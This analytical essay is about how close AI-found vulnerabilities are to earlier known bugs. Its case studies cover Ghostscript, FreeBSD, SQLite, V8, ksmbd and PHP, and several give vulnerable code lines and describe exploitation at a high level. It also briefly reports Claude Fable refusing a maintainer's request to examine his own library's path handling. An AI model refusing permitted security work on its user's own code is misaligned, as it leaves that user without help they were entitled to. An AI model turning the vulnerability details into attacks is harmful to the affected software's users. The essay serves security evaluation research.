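Let d(f, b) be the distance between a found bug f and an earlier bug b, on whatever scale the evaluator uses. If s is the designated seed and C is a collection of known bugs, then

distance to the designated seed = d(f, s)

distance to the nearest known bug = D(f, C) = the smallest d(f, b) for any b in C

The distance to the designated seed measures how far the system got from the bug it was given. If it was not given one, this distance is undefined rather than large. The distance to the nearest known bug measures how close the discovered bug is to those already in the collection.

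If the collection of known bugs includes the seed, the nearest known bug is at least as close to the discovered bug as the seed is, and may be much closer. For example, AFuzz found bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine using seeds from Chrome's. An old Firefox bug might resemble one of those discovered bugs more than the Chrome seed does.

Adding bugs to a collection can reduce the distance to the nearest known bug or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. Everything in the smaller collection is also in the larger one, so the old minimum is still available:

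if C ⊆ C′, then D(f, C′) ≤ D(f, C)

Suppose the closest bug in a project's own history is at distance 7 from the discovered bug. If the evaluator adds all public CVE records and one of them is at distance 2, the measured distance falls to 2. Adding another 10,000 unrelated records would not change it. Both distances are correct for their collections, so a reported distance doesn't mean much unless the evaluator names the collection.

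The effort put into the search matters for a similar reason. Nobody reads all of a large collection, so the closest bug an evaluator finds gives only an upper limit on the true distance. A careless search makes a discovery look more original, and the discoverer, who often does the search, has little incentive to look harder.

The collection also needs a cut-off date. Once the found bug is public, any up-to-date collection contains it, and the distance is zero. For judging skill, the natural cut-off is the day the search began, but the dates on CVE records don't reliably show what was public by then. Willison (2026), in *28th August 2026*, quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, as saying that GitHub used to assign him an identifier in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, and that he publishes the fixes in the meantime. A collection based on CVE dates could therefore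 leave out a bug whose patch was already public.

Distances are also hard to compare across years. AI systems are adding to the public record quickly, so equally good finds will tend to lie closer to a known bug each year. An evaluator could use a fixed collection that ends at an early date, but then a close copy of last month's bug might count as far from every bug in that collection.

If the evaluator grades each dimension separately instead of giving a single number, there may be several nearest bugs. One might be a different mistake in the same function, and another the same mistake in an unrelated program. Reporting both makes sense, because combining the lowest grade on each dimension would describe an earlier bug that never existed.

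### Which collection?

Four collections are plausible, and a near match means something different in each.

| Collection | What a near match suggests | What the collection leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own history | Someone who read the old fixes carefully could have found the bug | The same mistake in other projects |
| Public CVE records | Someone had already described the mistake, perhaps in another program | Fixes that never got an identifier |
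| What the agent opened during its run | The agent had an example to work from | Anything the model remembered from training |
| The model's training data | The model may have recognised the mistake from memory | Anything newer than the data |

If the agent's run was fully logged, the log is the best place to look for a known bug that influenced the search. A discovered bug with no close match in the log could still come from the model's memory of its training data. Finding no close match in the training data would be much stronger evidence that the model worked out for itself that something was wrong.

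The training data are the hardest collection to search. Outsiders usually have no access to them. The developer could search them for similar code, but would have more trouble finding the same mistake in code that looks different. For simple mistakes, the result of the search is also predictable, because training data that include much of the world's public code presumably contain many examples of most common ones.

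Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers, and do worse on software that doesn't, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. A bug in obscure software could therefore be hard for a model to find even if the mistake itself is common.

### Ghostscript: Claude finds its own seed

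In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 found a bug in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. They gave the model a virtual machine with the latest source code, standard command-line tools, debuggers and fuzzers. They didn't give it a seed or any special instructions for using the tools.

Claude first tried fuzzing and then read the code, but found nothing significant. It then turned to Ghostscript's commit history and quickly found a security-relevant change. According to Cyber Security News, the change had added a bounds check to font handling, and Claude reasoned that the code must have been vulnerable before then. Claude looked for other calls to the same function and found one in `gdevpsfx.c` that lacked the check. It confirmed the bug by writing a file that crashed Ghostscript.

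Claude had no designated seed, but the project's history contained a very close bug, and Claude had opened the commit that fixed it. The two bugs had the same root cause and differed only in location. If a person had given Claude that commit, this would have been ordinary variant analysis, and the distance between the bugs would have been the same. The distance therefore doesn't measure the additional skill Claude showed in thinking to search the history after two other methods had failed, and in picking out a useful commit. Reporting "no seed" would be accurate but would leave out the example Claude worked from, while reporting only the small distance would leave out that Claude found the example itself.

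News coverage left out some of this. The Hacker News (2026) mentions the commit history and a missing bounds check, but not the earlier fix. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude discovered the flaw and then checked whether a similar one existed elsewhere. In Anthropic's account, Ghostscript's developers had already fixed the first bug, and Claude discovered the similar one.

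The case also shows that CVE records can omit known bugs. About two weeks after the announcement, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noted that none of the post's three example bugs seemed to have a CVE identifier. The commit that apparently fixed the Ghostscript bug was public, but the bug report it cited was not. Anyone comparing a new Ghostscript bug with CVE records alone at that point would have missed this one, however similar the two were.

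### OpenSC: a risky habit instead of a bug

Another example was OpenSC, a tool for working with smart cards, where fuzzing and reading the code also failed. Claude then searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse, including `strcat`, which joins one piece of text to another without checking that the result fits in the buffer. It found a place where OpenSC used `strcat` several times in a row and could overflow the buffer. Existing fuzzers had rarely reached this code because many conditions have to hold before the program runs it.

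The search started from a risky coding habit rather than a particular bug. Such a habit in effect summarizes many earlier bugs, so the distance depends heavily on which collection of known bugs it is measured against. The published account doesn't mention Claude opening an earlier fix, so the material from its run may contain no near match. Public CVE records almost certainly contain other overflows from unchecked uses of `strcat`, and the training data must contain many warnings about it. If only root cause counts, the nearest known bug is probably at distance zero.

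Even so, Claude had less information to start from than in Ghostscript. The Ghostscript commit identified both the function and the missing check, so Claude only had to look through that function's callers. In OpenSC, Claude had to work out which uses of a common function were dangerous.

The post's remaining example is in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The library relied on the assumption that compressing data always makes it smaller. Claude worked out from the details of the compression method how an image could make the compressed data larger than the original. Of the three finds, this is probably the farthest from known bugs, but Carlini and colleagues don't report searching for earlier programs that relied on the same assumption.

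### FreeBSD: a close relative from 2007

CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD bug mentioned earlier, also had no designated seed. In the search that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, each agent ran without internet access and was told, in effect, to find a vulnerability. To avoid repeated work, the researchers assigned each agent a different file, starting with those Claude had ranked most likely to contain bugs. After several hours and hundreds of FreeBSD kernel files, Mythos Preview reported the flaw and a working exploit.

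Anthropic's public record of the find, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, doesn't mention any similar earlier bug. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026) doesn't mention one either in *rpcsec_gss*, the message accompanying the fix, which cites only the 2008 commit that introduced the flaw.

But MIT had fixed a nearly identical flaw, CVE-2007-3999, in September 2007. That flaw was in MIT's version of Kerberos, a system that lets people and computers prove their identity over a network. Both bugs are in code for RPCSEC_GSS, a protocol for authenticating requests that one computer sends to another. MIT (2007) described its bug in enough detail for a direct comparison.

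| | MIT Kerberos, CVE-2007-3999 | FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Buffer | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes |
| Only limit on the length of the copied data | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Timing of the copy | Before authentication is complete | Before the code verifies the message |

Even the faulty line is the same. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) quotes it, and it matches the line in Anthropic's report character for character:

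`memcpy((caddr_t)buf, oa->oa_base, oa->oa_length);`

The sender of the message chooses `oa->oa_length`, the number of bytes to copy.

The source files show that the resemblance comes from a common origin. FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the kernel file with the flaw, has copyright notices from 2000 for the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song. FreeBSD's *svc_auth_gss.c*, a copy of MIT's file, has the same notices. The commit message for FreeBSD's *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC* also gives the code's origin as "an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes and fixes. FreeBSD's change log dates that commit to 6 August 2008, eleven months after MIT's repair. The kernel version followed in November.

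The two bugs are therefore siblings. Both projects started from Michigan's code, which almost certainly contained the flaw already. MIT fixed its copy, and FreeBSD then built on an old version that still had the flaw.

CVE-2007-3999 also has close relatives of its own:

- MIT's first patch forgot that other data already took up 32 bytes of the buffer. The MIT developer tlyu (2007), in *fix CVE-2007-3999 svc_auth_gss.c buffer overflow*, recorded a corrected patch the next day. Launchpad's *CVE 2007-4743* lists the remaining overflow under a separate identifier.
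- Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists repairs to two packages, Kerberos and a separate RPCSEC_GSS library, so people already knew that the flaw affected more than one package.
- Dickson (2014), in *Avoid buffer overruns by allocating buffer in svcauth_gss_validate()*, replaced the same 128-byte buffer in libtirpc, a Linux library.

On the rubric given earlier, the MIT and FreeBSD bugs score 0 for location, form and root cause. They score 1 for trigger path, because the messages go to different services, and 1 for ancestry. They are therefore closer to each other than Microsoft's and Apple's font bugs are.

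A search by weakness category could easily have missed the connection. *CVE-2007-3999* (2007), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, labels the Kerberos bug CWE-119, a broad category for buffer errors, while the FreeBSD bug has the label CWE-121. The function name, the buffer's name or the faulty line would have been better search terms.

When Nicholas Carlini reported the bug to FreeBSD, he worried that he had missed something obvious, because "this feels like something that would have been caught". Someone had already caught it in a different project.

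### Did Claude remember the Kerberos bug?

None of the published accounts shows that Claude remembered the Kerberos bug or used it. Its training data very probably included some of the public material on CVE-2007-3999. Claude could also have opened MIT's file during the search if its copy of FreeBSD's source was recent enough, because FreeBSD had added that file to its source tree by June 2025. The accounts don't list everything Claude opened.

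But the mistake is simple enough to spot without an example. The buffer holds 128 bytes, and the only check allows 400. Carlini and colleagues call the vulnerability relatively straightforward. If the agent's log mentioned Kerberos, that would suggest it had made the connection, but the agent could also have relied on memory without mentioning Kerberos.

This matters because Carlini and colleagues prefer testing on zero-days to benchmarks of known bugs, whose solutions a model may remember. They argue that a model can't have found a previously unknown bug by recalling it from the training data. That is reasonable for the exact bug, but in this case the same faulty line had been public since 2007, with an explanation of what was wrong with it.

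On the other hand, for 17 years the Kerberos records were available to everyone who examined FreeBSD's code, and the flaw remained. A close precedent doesn't help much if nobody thinks to compare the two projects. Carlini and colleagues attribute the find to scale, since a model can check every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone else has checked them. The find is good evidence that Mythos Preview can search thoroughly and build a working attack, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

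### When the seed is only a rumour

A search can also start from a hint that contains no bug. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml web library. Such a flaw can let an outsider reach files that a web server isn't meant to share. Someone had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable.

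In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes pointing an AI agent at the affected code before he had studied the patch in detail. He asked it to look into path normalisation, the step that converts a requested file path to a standard form. Claude Fable refused for security reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed and found several related issues, and his agent produced a working exploit against a local test server in under a minute.

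The hint told the agent where to look and what kind of problem to look for, but it didn't describe a faulty operation or a missing check. There is therefore no earlier bug from which to measure a distance. What an evaluator can estimate is how much of the search the hint removed:

information in the hint = log₂(possibilities before / possibilities after)

Suppose a project has 100 files and there are 50 kinds of mistake worth checking for, which makes 5,000 combinations, all equally likely. A hint that identifies one file and one kind of mistake leaves a single combination, so it provides about 12.3 bits of information. A hint that names only the file provides about 6.6 bits. A hint can therefore be vague about the bug and still remove most of the search.

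Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, another operating system, gives a rough idea of how much money knowing where to look could save. According to Carlini and colleagues, the run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, while the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. Someone who had known which run to start could have avoided nearly all of the total. This overstates the savings somewhat, because the other runs produced several dozen more findings and a repeat of the successful run might have failed.

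Madhavapeddy didn't repeat the test without the hint, so we can't tell how much the hint helped. A capable agent might have found the flaw if asked only to check the library. Willison's conclusion that the slightest hint can be enough is plausible, but it goes a little beyond the evidence because there was no such comparison and the hint included the location of the code.

Madhavapeddy also saw probes for the same kind of flaw on his own website about ten minutes after he published the proposed fix. Those attackers could read the patch, so the probes are evidence of how quickly people use a public fix, not of what they can do with only a rumour.

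He does cite an older experiment that included the missing comparison. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them with the CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them. Today's models are far more capable and may depend less on the descriptions, so the gap could now be much smaller. Repeating the comparison with shorter and shorter descriptions would show how little information a current model needs.

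An evaluator also has to notice any hints the agent was given. If a researcher directs an agent to one module because a colleague mentioned a problem there, the researcher has narrowed the search, even if the prompt mentions no bug.

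## How have published AI discoveries described their relation to earlier bugs?

Teams that publish AI discoveries often name the earlier bug or code change that the search started from, but they seldom explain how close the new bug is to it. Those that explain it use their own terms, such as "loosely related" or "same root cause". In most cases, as with Ghostscript, readers have to work out the distance themselves, using details that the teams published for other reasons.

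### Big Sleep's "loosely related" bug in SQLite

In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable bug in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero, which built Big Sleep with Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

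Each seed was a recent SQLite commit rather than a known vulnerability. The team removed trivial commits by hand, then gave the agent a commit's message and edits and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. It thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search, because the agent starts from a definite theory that one bug probably has a similar one somewhere.

The successful run began with a large commit that changed how SQLite looks up the conditions in queries on virtual tables. A virtual table is queried like any other, but program code supplies its rows. The agent guessed that any vulnerability would be in two functions of the query planner, which decides how SQLite carries out a query.

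The agent tried to run a version of the commit's test, which failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent therefore looked for an available virtual table and picked `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. Its new test went through the planner into `seriesBestIndex`, a `generate_series` function, and triggered a different bug there.

The planner passes a virtual table the column number for each condition, using −1 for the row's built-in identifier. `seriesBestIndex` subtracted 1 from this number and used the result as an array index without handling the −1 case. The index was then −2, so the program wrote to memory before the start of the array.

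The team calls the find "only loosely related" to the changes in the seed commit and says this is not uncommon when people do variant analysis. The commit and the bug both concern conditions on virtual tables, and a query on such a table reaches both. However, they are in different functions and involve different mistakes. According to the agent, the commit corrected a faulty mapping between conditions and their positions, whereas `seriesBestIndex` overlooked a special value. The find would not be a variant under Microsoft's definition, even though variant analysis produced it.

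It's hard to tell how much the commit helped. It drew the agent's attention to virtual tables, but the missing extension also contributed. In other runs the model used `generate_series` immediately, apparently because it had learned a lot about SQLite in training. The team reports no runs without a commit for comparison. A less serious SQLite flaw, found earlier by contestants in a US government AI competition, also influenced the team's choice of target.

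The team also tried to find the bug by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. It concluded that a fuzzer would find this bug quickly only if one of its starting inputs was already very close to the crashing input. The agent found the bug by starting from a commit about something else, so a bug can be far from all of a fuzzer's starting inputs and still be a few steps from an agent's seed.

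### One mistake in two of V8's compilers

Park and Yun compare one of the bugs that AFuzz found in V8 with its seed in much more detail. The seed was CVE-2025-10892, which Big Sleep had found in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. AFuzz's bug, CVE-2026-2649, was in another compiler, Turboshaft.

Both compilers turn a program into a network of operations and record how many inputs each operation has. They receive the count in a larger integer type but store it in 16 bits, which can hold at most 65,535. The only check for larger counts is in the debug version that developers use for testing. In the version that users run, a count of 66,000 silently becomes 464, and later stages of the compiler then access memory they shouldn't.

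To reach the seed bug, an attacker needs a JavaScript function with an enormous number of local variables. The found bug instead requires a program in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers also run, with tens of thousands of branches leading to one point.

Park and Yun write that the bugs "share a similar root cause" although the proofs of concept are "completely different". They think pattern-matching tools would miss the second bug because the two implementations are also completely different. That seems a little too strong. AFuzz's agent first looked for similar fields in Maglev, then ran text searches across other compilers, including one for 16-bit fields named `input_count`. This led it to Turboshaft, where the field has that name. The faulty statements therefore look somewhat alike, and a person with the right search term could have found the same line.

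But someone had to know what to search for, and finding the field didn't prove there was a bug. The agent also had to show that a real program could push the count past the limit. V8 caps the size of a single branch table just below what would be needed, so the agent combined two, a step that nothing in the seed suggested.

Park and Yun point out that Big Sleep had evidently investigated this family of bugs in Maglev, yet the Turboshaft bug remained until AFuzz found it. It isn't clear whether Big Sleep searched Turboshaft for the same mistake. If it did, a capable searcher missed a bug at a root-cause distance of zero.

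### What AFuzz's list of seeds leaves out

Park and Yun list the seed for each of the 59 bugs that AFuzz found, 40 of them in V8, 14 in Safari's JavaScriptCore and five in Firefox's SpiderMonkey. This is unusually open, but readers can't tell from a seed's issue number how it relates to the found bug. Park and Yun describe that relation for only two bugs, the Turboshaft bug and one in JavaScriptCore. They also give detailed case studies of two other V8 bugs, but don't explain the seeds.

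AFuzz found the JavaScriptCore bug by starting from CVE-2021-38001, a bug in V8. JavaScript engines keep caches that record where to find an object's properties. In the seed bug, V8's cache could pick the wrong object to read a property from. AFuzz found that JavaScriptCore "makes the same mistake in a different caching mechanism", and could read a value from an outdated object. The find is close to its seed in root cause but, because the engines are separate projects, far from it in location and ancestry.

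For the other 57, the short titles give some clues. The 40 V8 bugs came from 34 seeds, so several seeds led to more than one bug. If every bug shared its seed's root cause, bugs from the same seed should resemble each other.

| V8 seed | What AFuzz found from it |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10892 | The shortened count in Turboshaft, and a signed integer overflow |
| Issue 380604249 | Three faults in V8's code for RISC-V processors, and one in SpiderMonkey's code for LOONG64 processors |
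| Issue 385386138 | Missing checks on an object's prototype, one in V8 and one in JavaScriptCore |
| Issue 369685641 | An integer overflow, and a wrong comparison of groups of small decimal numbers |
| Issue 40092882 | Missing checks in V8's parser, and a failure in SpiderMonkey to release resources |

Judging by their titles, the two bugs found from issue 385386138 look like the same mistake. The two found from issue 40092882 seem to have little in common, so at least one of them is probably far from the seed. Titles are weak evidence, though, since the seed's root cause may connect the second pair at a more general level. Park and Yun also redacted parts of 13 titles to avoid revealing details before each vendor's disclosure deadline, 90 days after a fix is released.

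The list also includes a bug whose closest relative may be another discovery. AFuzz found that V8, on two types of processor, rounded numbers by adding 0.5 and then rounding down, which gives wrong answers for some values. It found the same method in JavaScriptCore. The two bugs came from different seeds, but they are probably closer to each other than either is to its seed. Identifying the nearest known bug to the later one would therefore require checking AFuzz's own earlier reports.

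Four of the 59 finds were duplicates of bugs that someone else had already reported. V8's own fuzzers had found one of them a day before Park and Yun reported it, so its distance to the nearest known bug was already zero, however far it was from its seed.

AFuzz's agents could also read V8's commit history. Park and Yun noticed that the agents tended to look only at the newest entries, so they built a tool that shuffles the list. An agent could therefore find other old fixes during a run, and the listed seed may not be the earlier bug that helped it most.

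### How much did the seeds help AFuzz?

Park and Yun tested this by removing the seeds and the stage of AFuzz that analyses each seed's root cause. The remaining stages searched V8's parser, interpreter and compilers for any bugs. Park and Yun ran this version once at each of three effort settings, which control how deeply the model reasons, with a budget of about $1,000 per run.

The table compares these runs with two versions that had seeds, one using the full AFuzz pipeline and the other using a single agent for all the work.

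| Effort setting | Bugs without seeds | Bugs with seeds, full pipeline | Bugs with seeds, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Low | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Across the three settings, the full pipeline found nine bugs with seeds for roughly $3,000, and the version without seeds found two for roughly $3,100. If each of the 11 bugs had been equally likely to be found with or without seeds, at least nine would have been found with seeds only about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes the bugs are independent, but they may not be, because the same bug could have been found in more than one setting. The evidence that seeds help is therefore decent, but it comes from very few bugs.

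It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the seeds and how much from the analysis stage. The single agent found 15 bugs in total without a separate analysis stage, which suggests that the stage isn't essential. But it was still told to analyse the seed, and it differed from the other versions in more than one way. At high effort, replacing the pipeline with a single agent made a bigger difference than removing the seeds and the analysis stage. Someone comparing two published systems could therefore mistake a better agent design for a better use of seeds.

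Seeds helped partly by spreading out the search. Without them, agents more often proposed ideas that overlapped with earlier ones, and each attempt cost between two and 20 times as much because the agent had to survey the code first. At high effort, the budget covered two attempts, compared with 39 seeds in the full pipeline. Earlier bugs may still have influenced the runs without seeds, because the agents could presumably read the commit history.

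AFuzz often failed to find a bug again from the same seed. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found in these experiments and reran it five times on each bug's seed. At high effort, the full pipeline rediscovered 15 of the bugs at least once, but succeeded in only 32 of the 105 runs. It found one fault in V8's code for ARM processors every time, and several others only once in five attempts. The rate at which a system rediscovers a bug from its seed is one possible measure of how far apart they are for that system, although a low rate can also mean that the bug is hard to trigger from any starting point.

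At high effort, 100 V8 seeds led the full pipeline to nine bugs in V8, five in SpiderMonkey and 14 in JavaScriptCore, Safari's engine. Surprisingly, JavaScriptCore yielded more bugs than V8, even though V8's code is closest to the seeds. Google has searched V8 heavily for years, so many of the nearest variants were probably gone, while fewer people may have looked for V8's mistakes in JavaScriptCore. Each figure comes from one small run, so the order of the three engines could easily change. The number of bugs found from a set of seeds evidently depends on how thoroughly others have already searched the target, as well as on distance.

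Other systems start from more recent bugs. According to Park and Yun, the ÆSIR system from the security company Trend Micro found 21 CVEs in AI infrastructure through variant analysis of new CVEs. Such recent seeds may have an advantage because fewer people have had time to look for their variants.

### A Linux bug found with no seed in the prompt

An earlier bug can also serve as a test question. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes finding a new bug in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel. Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model through its standard API, with no agent software or tools.

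Willison (2025) quotes Heelan's explanation that when a client logs off, ksmbd frees an object that another connection may still be using. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899* adds that the second connection gains access to the object by asking to join a session that the server is closing. Finding the bug requires thinking about two connections at once, and Heelan knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding a vulnerability of that kind.

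According to Upwind's *Linux kernel SMB 0-day vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 uncovered using ChatGPT o3*, the model found the bug during a benchmarking experiment in which Heelan gave it about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. According to a summary in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), o3 first rediscovered a known ksmbd bug, then found the new one after Heelan ran the prompt repeatedly.

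The known bug therefore seems to have been an expected answer in the benchmark, not an example for the model to follow. In that case, the distance to a designated seed is undefined. The known bug is still an obvious candidate for the nearest known bug because it was in the same module of the same project.

Heelan's choice of code also narrowed the search considerably. If the kernel had 40 million lines, a round number for illustration, selecting the right 12,000 would provide about 11.7 bits by the earlier formula for hints. That is nearly as much as naming one file and one kind of mistake in the 100-file example. A report that o3 found the bug without an example would be accurate but would leave out this help.

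### PHP: a new exploit for a known problem

Published accounts of the most prominent recent case describe its history differently. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif identified a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the firm Wiz independently discovered both.

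Both flaws occur when PHP has to abandon a request halfway through. In CVE-2026-109618, a request reaches PHP's memory limit while PHP is still preparing data, and PHP later treats the half-prepared data as complete. In CVE-2026-109619, a fatal error leaves PHP with a reference to memory from the abandoned request, and a later request then uses it. The two flaws share the same overlooked situation but involve different faulty operations, so their root-cause distance is 1 on the rubric.

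According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working for the foundation found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024 while fixing a different issue that the security firm Quarkslab had reported in an audit. The developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit the problem but found no concrete way to do it. In August 2026, Calif reported an attack with what the foundation calls the "same root cause", and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

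CVE-2026-109618 is the 2024 problem by the earlier test for whether a find is still the seed. Nobody had fixed the mistake, so a correct repair in 2024 would have removed it. The root-cause distance is therefore zero. In 2024 nobody had a trigger path to compare or an exploit to adapt. The new work was showing that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

AI's contribution to the exploit was large. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) say in *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account, that exploitation required a chain of steps close to the limit of what human researchers could manage in practice. They credit AI models with "turning a longstanding flaw into an exploit" and report that the models let them adapt working exploits to several web applications within hours. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI is skilled at exploitation, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a mistake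 nobody had noticed.

Calif's *php2shell* traces the history further back, to 2004, when Stefan Esser, now at Calif, found the first remotely exploitable flaw involving PHP's memory limit. In 2020, someone reported that long variables could use up PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind, but few people paid attention. Calif says the 2024 audit then rediscovered "the same OOM issue" (out of memory). The foundation credits its own developer with the 2024 find, while Calif credits the audit, so an evaluator who read only one account could be wrong about both the date and the discoverer of the nearest known bug.

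Calif reports that its researchers found the first part of the attack within days of beginning the audit, after "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings". Those findings served as a seed, though a person turned them into questions for the model. The researchers then used their own first find as the next seed. They looked for "better variants" and found two, which led to more reliable exploits.

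Calif's questions may have mattered a lot. Calif hadn't expected to find anything critical, because it believed every AI lab had already examined PHP extensively. The foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet its developers didn't learn how serious the memory-limit problem was until August. But the searches used different models and tools, and OpenAI and Wiz also found the flaw, so we can't conclude that the questions made the difference.

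Press coverage makes it hard to tell how the PHP discovery relates to the earlier bug. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) writes for Axios that the case proves AI can find critical flaws "humans missed for decades", but doesn't mention the 2024 find. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* instead refers to a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. The faulty code is decades old, but the developers had known about the problem for two years, and the second figure is the relevant one for judging novelty. During those two years, people had missed a way to exploit the bug.

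The number of discoveries is also uncertain. There are two CVE records, but Tzadik and colleagues describe four exploitable bugs that follow the same pattern, and say that PHP contains other variants, some of them probably still unrecorded. If an evaluator counted each of these as a separate find, most would be close variants of each other.

### Which accounts explain the relation?

The cases with enough published detail get these grades:

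| Pair | Location | Form | Root cause | Trigger path | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, seed commit and Big Sleep's find | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| V8, CVE-2025-10892 and CVE-2026-2649 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| V8's CVE-2021-38001 and JavaScriptCore's cache bug | 2 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| PHP, the 2024 problem and CVE-2026-109618 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None known in 2024 | 0 |

The root-cause grade for SQLite relies on the agent's reading of the commit, and the first three grades for PHP assume the foundation is right that the two are the same problem. A judge who thought the two V8 compilers looked nothing alike would give that pair a 2 for form.

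The rule for ranking pairs without weights doesn't place the SQLite bug farther from its seed than the Turboshaft bug is from its own, because the triggers differ more between the V8 bugs. Most people would still say the SQLite bug is farther. The finders' descriptions can't settle the ranking either, because "loosely related" describes the whole relation, while "similar root cause" covers only one dimension.

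| Account | Earlier bug or change it names | Words for the relation | Does it explain what the two share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero on SQLite | The seed commit | "Only loosely related" | Partly, through the agent's steps |
| Park and Yun on the V8 pair | CVE-2025-10892 | "Similar root cause" | Yes, with the differences |
| Park and Yun on the JavaScriptCore cache bug | CVE-2021-38001 | "The same mistake" | Briefly |
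| Park and Yun on 57 other finds | A seed for each | None | No |
| GCVE's summary of the ksmbd find | A known ksmbd bug, not identified | A rediscovery, then a new find | No |
| The PHP Foundation | The 2024 problem | "Same root cause" | Yes |
| Calif | Bugs from 2004 and 2020, and the 2024 audit | "The same OOM issue", for the audit | Yes, as a history |
| Sabin | None | "Missed for decades" | No |

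Most of these accounts name a precursor, but far fewer compare it with the new find in detail. The closest any comes to grading the relation is the phrase "only loosely related", from Google's team, which gave no test that other teams could use to tell a loose relation from a close one.

The wording probably also reflects what each writer wanted to explain. Park and Yun emphasise how different the code and triggers are because they argue that AFuzz can find bugs that pattern matching can't. The PHP Foundation emphasises that the root cause was the same, and also admits in that post that its developers took too long to fix it. Both descriptions may be accurate, but "completely different" and "same root cause" describe different dimensions. On root cause alone, the V8 and PHP pairs both score zero.

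## Can people grade the distance consistently?

People can probably agree on whether two reports describe the same bug, but it is much less clear whether they would agree on how far apart two different bugs are. No published study seems to have had several judges grade the similarity of pairs of vulnerabilities. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, such as recognising copied code, naming root causes and scoring severity, on which even trained people often disagree.

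### Graded schemes made for other purposes

The variant analysis guide from Trail of Bits includes an "abstraction ladder" with four levels, each a broader search pattern than the last.

| Level | What the pattern matches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The literal faulty code | Checking a particular fix |
| 1 | The same code with any variable names | Finding copied bugs |
| 2 | Code with the same structure | Auditing a component |
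| 3 | Any flow of untrusted input into a dangerous operation | Assessing a whole program |

In the guide's example, about user input in database queries, the number of matches rises from one at level 0 to 50 or more at level 3.

The ladder helps a searcher decide how widely to look, so it grades patterns rather than pairs of bugs. Someone could adapt it to pairs by recording the lowest level at which one pattern matches both bugs. The faulty lines in MIT Kerberos and FreeBSD are identical, so that pair would get level 0. The overflows in GIMP and libXcursor share a root cause but not code, so that pair would probably get level 3. But the grade would depend on who wrote the pattern, and level 3 would also cover many bugs with little else in common.

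Microsoft once made a similar distinction when setting bug bounties. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is certain that a program needs them, and this "speculative execution" can leak secret data. *Speculative Execution Bounty Launch* (Misner, 2018) offered up to $250,000 for a new category of speculative execution attack, but only up to $25,000 for an instance of a known flaw in Windows 10 or the Edge browser. Researchers had disclosed the first such flaws two months earlier, and Microsoft wanted to encourage work on the new class and on defences against it.

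The tenfold difference is between maximum payments, so it doesn't mean a new category is ten times as far from the known flaws. Microsoft was also paying for usefulness, offering up to $200,000 for a way around its existing defences. The announcement doesn't explain how to tell a new category from a new instance, so someone at Microsoft presumably had to judge each case.

### An illustrative rubric

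The table below turns the earlier rubric into yes-or-no questions and adds a row for exploitation. It is only an illustration that nobody has tested with real judges. If the judge answers yes to the first question, the grade is 0. If not, the judge answers the second question, where yes means 1 and no means 2.

| Dimension | Grade 0 if yes | Otherwise, grade 1 if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Is the faulty code in the same function, or its counterpart in a related program? | Is it in the same component? |
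| Form | Do the faulty statements match apart from names, values and layout? | Are they recognisably the same statements with some changes? |
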